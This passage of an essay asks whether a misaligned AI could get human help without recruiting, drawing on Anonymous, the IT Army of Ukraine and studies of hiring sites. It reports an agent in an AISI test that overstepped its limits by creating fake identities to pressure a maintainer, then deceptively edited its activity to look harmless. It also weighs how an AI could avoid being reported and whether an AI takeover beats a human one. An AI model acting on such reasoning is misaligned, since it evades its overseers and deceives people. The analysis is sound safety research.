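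It also can't choose the time or combine one volunteer's work with another's. Scattered help can be enough when a task needs only many small acts, as in some online campaigns. When a task needs several people to do different things in the right order, they have to communicate, which gives the police a chance to find them. The Paris attackers managed such a task, but they had training, money and an organisation behind them.

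Online coaches have struggled to improve volunteers' work without the expense of training them, because they know so little about the people they advise. In 2015 an IS member abroad encouraged Emanuel Lutchman, a mentally ill man in Rochester, New York, to attack a bar on New Year's Eve. The three people Lutchman believed were his partners were all working for the FBI, which lent $40 for the plot because he had no money. In India, IS coaches spent 17 months on a small group before the police, who had been listening to its calls, arrested the members.

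A few guided attackers have killed people, among them the two teenagers who murdered an elderly priest in Normandy in 2016. But an intelligence officer developing a spy can watch him for months before trusting him with anything, while a coach can judge a stranger only by his messages. In 2016 one IS coach tried to help Mohamed Jalloh, a former member of the US National Guard, by introducing him to a contact in the United States who turned out to be an FBI informant.

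## Anonymous and the IT Army of Ukraine as volunteer campaigns

A person who attacks alone after reading propaganda can't easily combine his work with anyone else's. Online campaigns partly solve this problem by giving strangers a meeting place, a shared target and a simple way to take part. Two of the largest have been Anonymous, a loose movement of hackers and activists that was strongest around 2011, and the IT Army of Ukraine, which a government minister launched in February 2022. Most of their participants count as volunteers because they responded to a public appeal.

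### How Anonymous worked

The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman studied Anonymous for six years and described it in her 2014 book *Hacker, Hoaxer, Whistleblower, Spy*. According to the Los Angeles Times (2014), Anonymous members began with jokes at anyone's expense and became more of a political movement. Anyone could use the name and propose an operation in a chat room. Others argued about the idea, and it went ahead if enough of them liked it.

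In December 2010, several payment companies stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing American diplomatic cables. Hazlitt describes Coleman watching on her laptop as participants voted and argued over denial-of-service attacks on the websites of PayPal, MasterCard and Visa. These attacks flood a website with traffic so that ordinary users can't reach it.

Thousands of people joined in, but a few participants who controlled large networks of hijacked computers did much of the damage. Most of the others probably added little to it, though they showed their support and made the operation look like a mass protest. Many had no technical skills. Coleman told The Society Pages that nearly everyone in her earlier research on open-source software had such skills, and that the diversity of people in Anonymous amazed her. Those who couldn't hack wrote statements, made videos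 and spread the news.

Small groups carried out the more difficult operations. The best known was LulzSec, which in 2011 broke into Sony's customer data and attacked the websites of the CIA and the *Sun* newspaper, according to Verso Books. One member, Tflow, who turned out to be a 16-year-old living in Britain, also helped protesters in Tunisia get around internet restrictions.

The FBI arrested another member, Hector Monsegur, in June 2011. He agreed to cooperate and kept talking to other hackers under his usual name, Sabu. In March 2012 American authorities announced charges against several people he had worked with. Synapse Social calls Monsegur the double agent who helped put Jeremy Hammond in prison. Hammond received ten years for breaking into the computers of Stratfor, a private intelligence company. American prosecutors also charged 14 ordinary participants over the attack on PayPal.

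Informers, whom Louis Beam had warned about, were most dangerous to the skilled hackers, who had to work together for months and trust one another. Volunteers in the crowd usually didn't know anyone they could betray.

The Anonymous name survived the arrests because anybody could use it, but the movement had lost some of its most capable people. It still had no reliable way to prevent mistakes or wasted effort. In 2014 participants published the wrong name for the police officer who had shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. *The IT Army of Ukraine* (Soesanto, 2022), a study for the Swiss university ETH Zurich, describes how three groups or individuals using the Anonymous name broke into the same Russian gas company at about the same time in April 2022, apparently by coincidence.

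### A minister's call for volunteers

The IT Army began with more central direction than Anonymous. Yegor Aushev, a Ukrainian technology entrepreneur, suggested a volunteer cyber army to Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, within two days of Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. On 26 February Fedorov announced the army on Facebook, Telegram and Twitter, promising Ukrainians "tasks for everyone". The first task listed 31 Russian banks, businesses and government websites. By 5 March the Telegram channel had 290,000 followers, according to Fortune (2022).

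The number of them who did anything is much harder to determine. Soesanto writes that nobody, including the IT Army itself, knows how many members it really has. The available figures measure very different things.

| Measure, all from 2022 | Number |
|---|---|
| Subscribers to the channel at its peak, 26 March | 307,165 |
| Foreigners regularly taking part by May, according to Russia's foreign ministry | more than 65,000 |
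| Members of the official discussion chat, June | about 3,200 |
| People who replied to a set of instructions posted on 9 March | 197 |

The first number is far too high as a count of attackers, because the subscribers included onlookers and Russians who wanted warning of attacks. The second comes from a hostile government, though CSIS's *The IT Army of Ukraine*, a short article from an American think tank, repeats it simply as an estimate. The last is far too low, because a person could take part without writing anything.

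The administrators helped the volunteers mainly by choosing targets, which other Telegram groups then passed on. When the administrators named a Chechen government newspaper on the afternoon of 18 March, the details appeared in another chat within three minutes and in five more channels and chats by eight that evening. Some of these groups were well organised. The Cyber Cossacks, for example, had teams of about 1,000 dedicated members who coordinated in their own chats.

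Volunteers also suggested targets to the administrators. In early April a user of the official chat suggested three times that the IT Army attack the system the Russian government uses to certify and tax alcohol. On 2 May the administrators made it the day's target and credited a subscriber. The Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* then reported that producers and distributors could not ship their goods for the May holidays because the system had failed.

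### The inner team

The IT Army also had an in-house team, which Soesanto thinks probably consisted of Ukrainian defence and intelligence personnel. Nobody discussed the team's operations in the public channel beforehand. In April 2022 the team put false statements criticising the war on the websites of Sukhoi, an aircraft maker, and Gazprom, the state gas company. In May it disabled RuTube, a Russian video site, for almost three days, starting on the night before Russia's Victory Day celebrations. The IT Army said "two specialists" had helped. The crowd of volunteers could make many sites slow or unreachable for a while, but an operation like the RuTube attack needed a few skilled people who could prepare in secret and choose when to act.

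The IT Army let anyone join its crowd of volunteers but was very wary of skilled strangers. In March 2022 the Belarusian Cyber Partisans, who had already attacked the computers of the Belarusian railways to hinder Russian troop movements, offered it intelligence, tools and joint operations. Six weeks later the Partisans still had no direct contact with the IT Army. Soesanto suggests that the IT Army didn't know who the Partisans were, whether to trust them or what to do if they acted on their own.

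The CIA faced a similar problem with Adolf Tolkachev, since the volunteers who can help most can also do the most harm if they are secretly working for the other side. A person who runs simple software at home learns almost nothing worth betraying, so a campaign has little reason to vet him. A campaign can therefore let 300,000 strangers join its crowd and still turn away a proven group that wants to work with its core.

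Accounts differ on how much the Ukrainian state controls the IT Army. The ministry that launched it told the news site The Record that it is a separate volunteer community (*How Ukraine's volunteer hackers have created a 'coordinated machine' around low-level attacks*). Soesanto finds it hard to believe that Ukraine's intelligence services would leave such a group alone in wartime. CSIS cites a single participant, a Dutch hacker, who described 25 to 30 "generals" from the secret service and ministries, with skilled hackers as "colonels" below them. Complete separation seems unlikely, because according to Lawfare the IT Army itself acknowledged in October 2022 that it had obtained data on Russian taxpayers together with Ukraine's Special Operations Forces.

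### Measurements of the volunteers' attacks

*Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) measures what low-level hackers on both sides did between January and June 2022. It uses about 275,000 valid reports of defacements, in which someone breaks into a website and changes what it displays. Hackers submit these reports to public archives to build a reputation. The paper also uses data on 1.7 million denial-of-service attacks recorded by sensors around the world, 441 announcements from the IT Army's channel, and interviews with two people from teams that had defaced Russian or Ukrainian sites.

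Attacks rose steeply and soon fell back. Russian sites accounted for 0.6 per cent of the world's recorded defacements on the day before the invasion and 14.5 per cent on the day itself. But that 14.5 per cent was only 209 defacements, and one person made 178 of them. Defacements returned to their usual level after about two weeks. The wave of denial-of-service attacks lasted about a month. Attacks on Russia peaked on 6 March, with 1,137 victims, and those on Ukraine peaked on 31 March, with 1,296.

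Ukrainian sites suffered 69 defacements at the wartime peak on 26 February, fewer than the 187 they suffered on 1 February, more than three weeks before the invasion. The researchers could not find a reason for the earlier spike. Over the six months, Russia and Ukraine together accounted for about 2 per cent of all defacements.

As in Anonymous, a few people did most of the work. Ten attackers carried out 54 per cent of the defacements of Russian sites after the invasion. One of them defaced 764 sites on 25 May, nearly all on a single server. That was more than a sixth of the Russian total for the six months. Few attackers showed much interest in the war, and one interviewee said, "I join fast and leave fast". Only 389 of the 5,899 defacements of Russian and Ukrainian sites carried messages supporting either side, while nearly half were done for amusement or reputation.

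The IT Army's lists had almost no influence on these people. Of the 3,845 targets it promoted, only 59 also appeared among the defacements, and none of those were defaced on the day of the announcement. Denial-of-service attacks matched the lists much more closely, at 707 of 2,291 internet addresses, or 31 per cent. Interest in the channel also fell, and by May and June new instructions drew only about a quarter of the response the first set had drawn in March.

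Vu and colleagues conclude that the low-level volunteers played a minor and brief part in the war. This is convincing for the hobbyists who defaced websites but less certain for the IT Army's regulars, because the sensors recorded only one type of denial-of-service attack and would have missed traffic that volunteers sent directly to a target. The researchers also left out leaks and state operations, so their results provide very little evidence about the in-house team.

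*Yet Another Diminishing Spark* (2025), which examines low-level attacks during the war between Israel and Hamas, describes a Cyber Army of Palestine modelled on the IT Army. The Cyber Army opened its Telegram channels a week after Hamas's attack of October 2023. Its main channel attracted just over 13,000 subscribers, less than a tenth as many as the IT Army's.

### The case that the IT Army mattered

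Ukrainian officials and the IT Army's members argue that it helped by using up Russia's time and money. Serhii Prokopenko of Ukraine's National Cyber Security Coordination Center told The Record that volunteer hackers had made Russia move resources from attacking Ukraine to defending itself. This is plausible, since a bank has to prepare for attacks even if most fail. But Prokopenko has an interest in praising the volunteers, and the article gives no figures for the resources Russia moved.

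The IT Army's spokesman, who calls himself Ted, accepts that its attacks won't win the war but hopes they will wear people down, disrupt business and force companies to spend more on security. About two years into the war, he said the attacks had affected more than 400 Russian companies in the previous year. The CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit in Geneva, had detected at least 92 attacks by the group over both years. Both numbers could be right, because one attack can affect several companies, but much of the IT Army's record is based on its own claims.

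Some of the disruption was real. CEPA describes an attack that drove the largest telecom operators in Russian-occupied Ukraine offline, and the Russian providers blamed Ukrainian hacker groups. In March 2025 an attack on the internet provider Lovit interrupted service in Moscow and St Petersburg for three days. The Record's *Lengthy disruption of Russian internet provider claimed by Ukrainian hacker group* reports that some residents couldn't get into their apartment buildings because the intercoms stopped working. Russia's internet regulator confirmed the attack but did not confirm who was behind it.

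The IT Army may also have helped its own members. Ted said that for most of them the work was "compensation for the guilt of not being on the front lines". Vu and colleagues might not disagree. They accept that the volunteers' attacks had value as propaganda and as gestures of support, but reject the idea that the attacks contributed much to the fighting.

Soesanto objects instead that Western observers see random volunteers conducting meaningless attacks and overlook the organisation behind them. In a later journal article, he adds that the group could become a much more serious threat because it can adapt and keep attracting participants. His argument is compatible with the measurements, which mostly concern people outside that organisation. The crowd's attacks seem to have been a real but usually temporary nuisance. They had more effect when someone chose a vulnerable target and kept people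 working on it, as with the alcohol system.

### Keeping a crowd at work

Volunteers' interest was the hardest thing to maintain. The IT Army's channel lost almost 48,000 subscribers between its peak and 10 June 2022, and CSIS puts the subscriber count at 170,000 in August 2023. Soesanto thinks the most likely reasons were that the novelty wore off, the tasks were repetitive and the attacks had little visible effect on the war. The organisers also seem to have struggled to find new targets. By May 2022 they were often reposting old ones, and on some days they posted none.

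They responded by asking less of volunteers, who can now install software that updates itself and runs in the background. Kyiv Post reports that volunteers can also schedule their participation and compete on a leaderboard. Because someone who installed the software may go on contributing long after he has stopped reading the channel, falling engagement is a poorer guide to the group's strength than it was in 2022.

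Its Russian opponents also offer money. The Moscow Times' *Pro-Russian Hacker Group Gamifies Cyberattacks on Europe With Crypto Rewards* (2026) reports that NoName057(16), which attacks European governments and companies, calls participation a "patriotic online game" and pays volunteers in cryptocurrency. Payment may keep volunteers whose enthusiasm has faded, but the group has to find the money.

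Fear can drive volunteers away. One hacker whom Vu and colleagues interviewed stopped after news reports of his team's attacks made him afraid of arrest. The IT Army's attacks are illegal even under Ukrainian law, and foreign participants could face prosecution where they live. Pia Huesch, of the British defence think tank RUSI, told The Record that civilians who directly participate in hostilities also lose their legal protection from attack.

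The IT Army was still active in 2025, though The Record notes that it publicly claimed fewer attacks than at the start of the war. F6, a Russian cybersecurity company, still ranked it as the most active hacking group attacking Russian digital infrastructure. Some of its skilled members may have left. *The Cyber Corps* (Soesanto, 2026) refers to a split inside the IT Army and examines a small group that appeared on Telegram in July 2024 and said that officers of Ukraine's military intelligence service had created it.

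## Whether a misaligned AI would have to ask for help

The IT Army of Ukraine gained hundreds of thousands of subscribers because a minister appealed for them in public. A misaligned AI could hardly do the same without alerting the people who might switch it off. But John Walker and Robert Hanssen approached Soviet intelligence unasked, and some people might help an AI in the same way. The argument that it could do without recruiting has five premises:

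1. At some stage the AI gains from acts that people must perform.
2. Asking people to perform them is costly or risky for it.
3. Enough people would help unasked.
4. Some of them would have the access and skill it needs.
5. Their uncoordinated help would add up.

The AI has no need to recruit if people have nothing to offer it, but in that case volunteers don't matter either. If the AI can ask for help with little effort or risk, volunteers may still be useful, but it has little reason to wait for them.

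### Acts that people must perform

The UK government's 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* observed that AI was confined almost entirely to the digital world, so the most immediate dangers were that it would manipulate people or exploit flaws in software. The paper also mentions people who believe that advanced AI systems will be "natural successors to humanity", when explaining why somebody might deliberately dismantle an AI's safeguards or give it a goal that reduces human control. Gizmodo called these people "AI sympathizers", a phrase that the paper's discussion of losing control doesn't use. Such people might create the danger, whereas the third premise concerns people who help an AI that already has goals of its own.

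The UK's Government Office for Science described five scenarios for 2030 in which people and machines play different roles. In one, AI agents seize data and computing power to finish their tasks, and although most users try to prevent this, some use the agents to cause harm. In another, a company has connected a very capable AI to robots that carry out physical tasks, so the AI would presumably need less help from people. According to The Journal (2023), the office also wrote that an AI would have to outpace people's countermeasures, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off before it could threaten humanity. People run most of those systems and can turn off the machines, so help from a few of these people could matter a great deal.

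Robots might make such help unnecessary fairly soon. Cotra (2026) argues in *Self-sufficient AI* that within five to ten years, a population of AI systems could plausibly be able to survive and grow indefinitely without people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she explains that robots would operate these systems' factories, mines and chip plants. Her opponent in that debate, Timothy B. Lee, thinks this could take 50 years or longer, according to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*. He points to the slow progress of robotics and self-driving cars.

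Even if Lee is right, an AI wouldn't necessarily need sympathisers for 50 years. Miners and electricians work for wages, and most of them don't know who will use the copper or the power. An AI that controlled enough money could depend on them as any company does.

For computer work, other AIs may be better helpers than people. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and have more resources, which would give them the advantage if they acted together. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a small example of agents helping each other. During a cybersecurity test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

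People would still have to perform some physical tasks, and some tasks that an organisation's rules require a person to do. In the same test, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer had to approve the code and refused. The first premise is therefore true of at least some present systems.

### When help would change an AI's decision

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out when it would make sense for an AI to seek power. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, starts with an AI that can make plans, carry them out and care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. Its choice then depends on five things:

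- how good its best alternative to seeking power is
- how much it values what it would get by succeeding
- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way
- how likely it is to succeed
- how bad failure would be

Carlsmith mainly discusses attempts to take over the world, but he says the framework also covers smaller steps, such as deceiving people or interfering with a shutdown. He argues that the classic case for worrying about AI assumes a system that could take over very easily and in many ways. Human help would add very little to such a system's chances. If the system had a 99 per cent chance of succeeding alone, even a perfect helper could add only one percentage point.

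Help is more likely to change an AI's decision when the choice is close. Suppose an AI values success at 100, after allowing for anything it dislikes doing along the way, and failure at 0. If its best alternative is worth 60, it should make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance it would hold back, but helpers who raised the chance to 65 per cent would change its decision. The same helpers would make no difference if the alternative were worth 30, because the AI would try without them, or if it were worth 90, because the AI would hold back even with their help.

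If training has made the AI reluctant to deceive people, a willing helper may also be easier for it to work with, because it may not need to deceive someone who already wants it to succeed.

In a 2025 version of the framework, Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI could overpower everyone else if AI capabilities rose extremely fast. But he doesn't think this is obvious, because slightly weaker AIs would already exist and some of them would be guarding it. There could then be a period when an AI was strong enough to consider trying this but far from sure of winning. The first premise is most plausible for that period, which might be short.

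### How cheaply an AI could approach people

A serious objection to the second premise is that an AI that already talks with very many people can approach each of them with almost no extra effort, while an intelligence officer may spend months on one possible recruit. Users tell the AI about their jobs, debts and quarrels, so it learns much of what an officer would have to find out. It may also be good at winning users over. The UK government paper describes a companion chatbot that quickly built trust and intimacy with its users, and cites evidence that language models tend to respond as if they shared a user's views.

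An AI may not have to persuade anyone of its cause, because it could hire people who do a task without knowing whom or what it serves. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

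Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks listed on the site on 20 February. Posters had submitted 99 of them through connections designed for software rather than through the ordinary website. The median price was $25 per worker, and the tasks had together attracted almost 51,000 applications. The site's data described the poster as human for 300 tasks, including all 99 posted through the software connections, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI was hiring them.

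A person can use the same connections as an AI agent, so the figure of 99 doesn't show that agents were acting on their own in a third of cases. Mehta and Deshkumar found only suggestive signs of agents posting tasks without being told to. They had clearer evidence of people using the site for abuse, such as fraud and impersonation, which basic screening could have caught.

A later study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), covers many more tasks. It analysed 779 tasks collected on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Almost half (378) required someone to act in the physical world. The posters of 72 tasks (9 per cent) were labelled as an agent or bot, and those tasks came from only 20 account names. This doesn't show that agents had become less active since February, because the earlier study counted connections and this one counted labels.

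Much less hiring seems to take place than the number of advertisements suggests. YeckehZaare found that requesters had cancelled more than half of the listings, and that two rival sites were nearly empty. In February, 35 of the 37 tasks marked as completed showed no worker hired. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes looking for work on the site and earning nothing. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job advertisements, but this figure may count places for workers rather than separate tasks. In February, the site claimed 12,049 tasks on its homepage, exactly the total number of places across the 303 listings.

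However, plenty of evidence suggests that people will apply. An AI with money and a routine task could probably find someone to do it, if not through this site then through an ordinary one. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI as a person, so when an AI hires someone, it may be unclear who is responsible for what the worker does.

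Such workers, like the photographers in the Chinese ministry's warning about foreign spies, are neither volunteers nor recruits in the usual sense. An AI might therefore manage without recruits even if nobody sympathised with it.

### The risk that someone reports it

Anyone an AI approaches openly can report it. The table gives the chance that at least one person reports it, assuming each person decides independently.

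| People approached | If 1 in 100 would report it | If 1 in 1,000 would | If 1 in 10,000 would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

An AI that can easily approach 10,000 people is thus likely to be reported even if almost all of them keep quiet. One report could also harm the AI more than it would harm an intelligence service. If a recruit turns in his handler, the handler's other agents may stay hidden. But a developer who believes a user's report may be able to search stored conversations for similar approaches, then retrain or withdraw every copy of the system. Investigators could also pose as willing helpers, as the FBI did with Jonathan Toebbe.

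Whether an AI should ask a particular person or wait for him to volunteer depends on what each choice adds. Asking is better if

A misaligned AI would benefit from asking a person for help if the expected gain from asking were greater than the expected harm. The expected gain is the amount by which asking raises the chance that the person helps, multiplied by the value of that help. The expected harm is the chance that the person reports the AI, multiplied by the harm a report would do.

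Suppose 5 per cent of people would help if asked, 0.1 per cent would help unasked and 2 per cent would report the request. Asking is worthwhile only if the harm from a report is less than about two and a half times the value of the help. An AI that expected a report to end in its shutdown would probably wait for volunteers.

Choosing people carefully could reverse this. If half of a group would help when asked, 1 per cent would help unasked and only one in 1,000 would report the request, asking is worthwhile unless a report would do more than about 490 times as much harm as one person's help would do good. Nobody knows how well an AI could identify such people. Human recruiters often misjudge people, as the Islamic State's online coaches did.

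Disguised requests are much safer for the AI than open ones. A worker it pays to photograph a building has little to report and may never learn that anything was wrong. The risk of being reported should therefore discourage the AI from asking people to help it knowingly, but it matters much less when the AI hires them for tasks that look harmless.

The AI Security Institute's test is also evidence against assuming that caution would stop an AI from approaching people. An agent researched the open-source project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another name. AISI discovered this through unusual network traffic, not a complaint from anyone the agent had contacted.

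Such behaviour was uncommon even in the test. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, and 17 of them came from one model. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and errors in the instructions led some agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge legitimately. It isn't clear when they realised that they were dealing with real people. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The agent was trying to finish an assigned task, so its conduct is weak evidence of how an AI with long-term plans would weigh the risk of exposure.

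### Whether scattered help would add up

The record of undirected volunteers gives the fifth premise only limited support. Most attackers with no known direction did little damage, though a few killed people. The IT Army's volunteers achieved the most when its administrators kept them on a well-chosen target, and hackers using the Anonymous name once duplicated one another's work.

Whether a misaligned AI could rely on volunteers without asking for help depends largely on the task. Suppose five volunteers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of doing their part at the right time. A task that needs all five parts would succeed about 3 per cent of the time, while a task that needs only one of them would succeed about 97 per cent of the time. Saving a copy of a system that its developer wants to delete might take only one person. Building and running a data centre takes many people doing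 different jobs in the right order, and volunteers who never communicate are very unlikely to manage it.

An AI could make the help of scattered volunteers more useful by fitting its own actions around theirs, which would supply some of the organisation they lack. The Islamic State could seldom finish what a stranger in another country had started, but an AI might notice that somebody had removed one of its restrictions and take advantage at once, without ever contacting that person.

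However, the volunteers would have to guess what the AI needed. Louis Beam expected his followers to read about other people's attacks and copy them, and the IT Army published lists of targets. A misaligned AI that hides its aims gives its sympathisers nothing to copy. They might help the wrong system, or act so conspicuously that developers tighten their security. If the AI published instructions, it would not have to approach people one by one, but it would also warn everyone else.

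The second and fifth premises therefore conflict to some extent. The more an AI hides to avoid the risks of asking for help, the less its volunteers know about how to help. Unasked help is more likely to be useful when one obvious act is enough than when the AI needs others to complete a long project.

### Handing over power without taking sides

People might also give AI systems power without wanting to help them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. People influence these societal systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because their work is necessary. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of output.

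If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of this influence. Companies that insisted on close human supervision might lose business to companies that gave AI more freedom. A state that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes would reinforce each other, because companies that profited from replacing people could spend some of that money influencing politics and public opinion.

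This account does not require an AI to seek power or anyone to sympathise with one. A manager who lets an AI choose the firm's suppliers to save money is neither a volunteer nor a recruit, because he has not offered to help the AI against other people and nobody has asked him to. The UK government paper describes the same possibility and adds that an AI that did seek influence would gain it more easily if people had already handed over significant control.

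The argument rests mainly on incentives rather than on cases of people permanently losing control. Companies already delegate decisions to software and sometimes take them back, and voters could restrict AI while they still had the power. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would face pressure in the economy, politics and culture at once, which would make it hard to use one to protect the others. This is plausible if AI becomes cheaper or better than people at almost every job. If people keep an advantage in many jobs, they will probably keep much of their influence.

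A misaligned AI could not rely on this process of people handing over decisions to get a particular act done on a particular day. A manager who is happy to let the AI choose suppliers would still normally obey an order to switch the AI off, whereas a committed sympathiser might not. But the AI no longer needs a person's permission for each decision that is handed over, so sympathisers would become less valuable to it as people handed over more decisions.

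## Who might offer to help a misaligned AI

The argument that a misaligned AI could do without recruiting depends on its third premise, that enough people would take the AI's side and help it unasked. A manager who lets an AI choose suppliers to save money has not taken its side. Someone who does has to sympathise with AI, believe that this sympathy extends to the particular system that needs help, and then act on it, which many sympathisers may never do.

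### Successionists

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the dominant intelligence. Its most active organiser is Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm and hopes for a "worthy successor". Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him defining this as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and, as a result, moral value. Faggella expects humanity to fade out soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do, arrives. He doubts that people will have much control over this, but thinks they might arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

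In June 2025 he held a gathering at a San Francisco mansion. Kylie Robison described it for WIRED in *Inside the AI Party at the End of the World*. He told his guests that a worthy successor should be conscious and should keep developing so that it can have new kinds of experience. He also called the current race to build AGI reckless.

A second symposium followed that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and suggested that AI might carry the flame much further. Over drinks, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that he would accept human extinction, because AI learns from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Others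 wanted to improve people rather than replace them, and not everyone used the word "successionist".

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed today's humans. He argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that humanity has no unified government or agreed view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He encourages people to be proud of these successors, as they might be of their children.

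Patel accepted all four steps but was not reassured by them. He pointed out that future Nazis would be human too, and nobody would happily hand power to them. Sutton replied that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change, though he wants any change to be voluntary.

A third strand, effective accelerationism or e/acc, sets fewer conditions. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, describes it as a "meta-religion" based on faith that the universe tends towards more intelligent systems. According to Vox, he thinks people should develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even if this harms humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen has called e/acc thinkers his "patron saints".

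Some scholars would accept a successor only in particular circumstances. The cosmologist Martin Rees's condition is that the successor be conscious, according to the title of a podcast episode by Faggella, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue in *Human Extinction and AI* that humans have absolute intrinsic value and ought to survive, but that a successor might preserve some of that value if a disaster such as an incurable virus were about to wipe them out.

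Few of these people have an obvious reason to help a misaligned AI. Faggella wants a successor that meets his standard, so he would owe nothing to an AI that fell short. He might even fight it, since an unworthy AI that took over could prevent a worthy one from existing. His January 2026 conversation with Wright (2026), in *AI After Us*, included a segment on succession scenarios to avoid. Sutton wants change to be voluntary, which counts against helping an AI impose itself, and anyone who thinks the outcome is inevitable has no need to help bring it about.

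The e/acc position could more easily justify helping a misaligned AI, because it is less specific about what the AI should be like. But its supporters can already advance their cause legally by building and funding AI companies. Disabling a safeguard for a system that its own developers wanted to shut down would be a big departure from what most of them do now.

### An AI that appears worthy

These conditions protect people only if successionists can tell whether an AI meets them. Nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness. An AI trained on many human descriptions of inner experience can produce more of them, whether or not it is conscious. It can also learn from published essays and podcasts what a worthy successor is supposed to care about.

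A successionist is therefore in much the same position as a service trying to decide whether a volunteer is a dangle. Suppose that one in ten very capable AIs would be a worthy successor, and that a successionist would accept 90 per cent of the worthy ones and half of the others. Out of 100 very capable AIs, he would accept nine that were worthy and 45 that were not, so five out of six of the AIs he was ready to help would be unworthy.

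A sympathiser could improve his odds by waiting, since a longer acquaintance might expose a false successor. But he has little time if he thinks developers are about to delete the system. By contrast, the CIA could ignore Adolf Tolkachev's approaches for a year because he kept coming back.

The definition Sutner quotes makes the problem worse because it treats moral value as a consequence of capability, intelligence and the ability to survive. An AI that escaped its developers and resisted every attempt to stop it would have shown a good deal of all three. Faggella's requirement that the AI be conscious guards against this, but consciousness is the hardest condition to check.

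### The humanist reply and why successionism spreads

Humanists object that successionists ask which species is more valuable without saying to whom. Vox argues that no one can measure value from a cosmic vantage point, because a thing can only be valuable to someone, and people are valuable to themselves. On this view, people need no further justification for wanting humanity to continue, just as a family doesn't have to prove that it deserves its house more than a cleverer family would.

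Other humanist arguments don't depend on that claim. Every quality proposed as the thing to maximise in place of human life seems to leave something out. For example, if complexity is what matters, then by one standard mathematical definition the ideal universe would be random noise. Most people also want their children and grandchildren to inherit the world, so a successor could take over only by force, by deception, or by persuading them to give that up. The decision to hand over the world also can't be reversed. If AI turned out not to be conscious, a universe full of it might contain no experience, whereas a civilisation that waited a few centuries to find out would lose comparatively little.

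Successionists answer some of these objections by pointing out that people once denied moral standing to slaves, women and animals, and that excluding AI may be the same mistake. They also doubt that anything recognisably human will exist in a million years. Vox concedes the second point. It quotes Pope Leo's call in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* to "remain profoundly human", but finds this too little guidance, because humans have been changing themselves since farming altered the shape of their jaws.

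The argument from irreversibility seems to me the strongest.

It holds even if successionists are right that an AI could matter as much as a person, since they could still choose the wrong AI.

Some critics think successionism is popular because it is comforting. Many people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but they also want to think well of themselves. Believing that AI's triumph is noble or inevitable removes the conflict. If this explanation is correct, successionism should be most common among people who work on AI, and it should spread as AI improves.

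But almost any belief can comfort somebody. Believing that doom is near may also flatter people by letting them feel they know an important secret. Some successionists may never have felt any conflict, and others reached their view by thinking about consciousness and ethics. The explanation covers why the idea spreads, not whether it is true.

### People who think AI would rule better

A person can want humanity to survive and still prefer an AI in charge. The most careful argument of this kind is *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a Forethought essay by the researcher Tom Davidson. It compares an AI that takes over the world with a person or small group that uses AI to do so.

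Davidson expects the average future AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human, because of how each acquires its character. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and so does ordinary life when nobody is looking. Developers reward AI for seeming kind and honest, and they can monitor it far more closely than society can monitor a person.

However, an AI or a human that seizes power is unlikely to be average. An AI takeover would mean that the AI's training had failed badly. Davidson suggests that this failure might be partial, with developers giving the AI fairly good values but failing to make it accept human control. A human who takes over would probably be unusually self-obsessed and callous, and might be vengeful or sadistic in ways that an AI would not. On balance, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than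 a human one.

He also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks such as writing software. These tasks reward making progress and using resources well, and the systems may get much less training in kindness. An AI with those drives might waste most of the future. His opening premise is also questionable, because training that rewards an AI for seeming kind could produce either a kind AI or one that has learned to seem kind.

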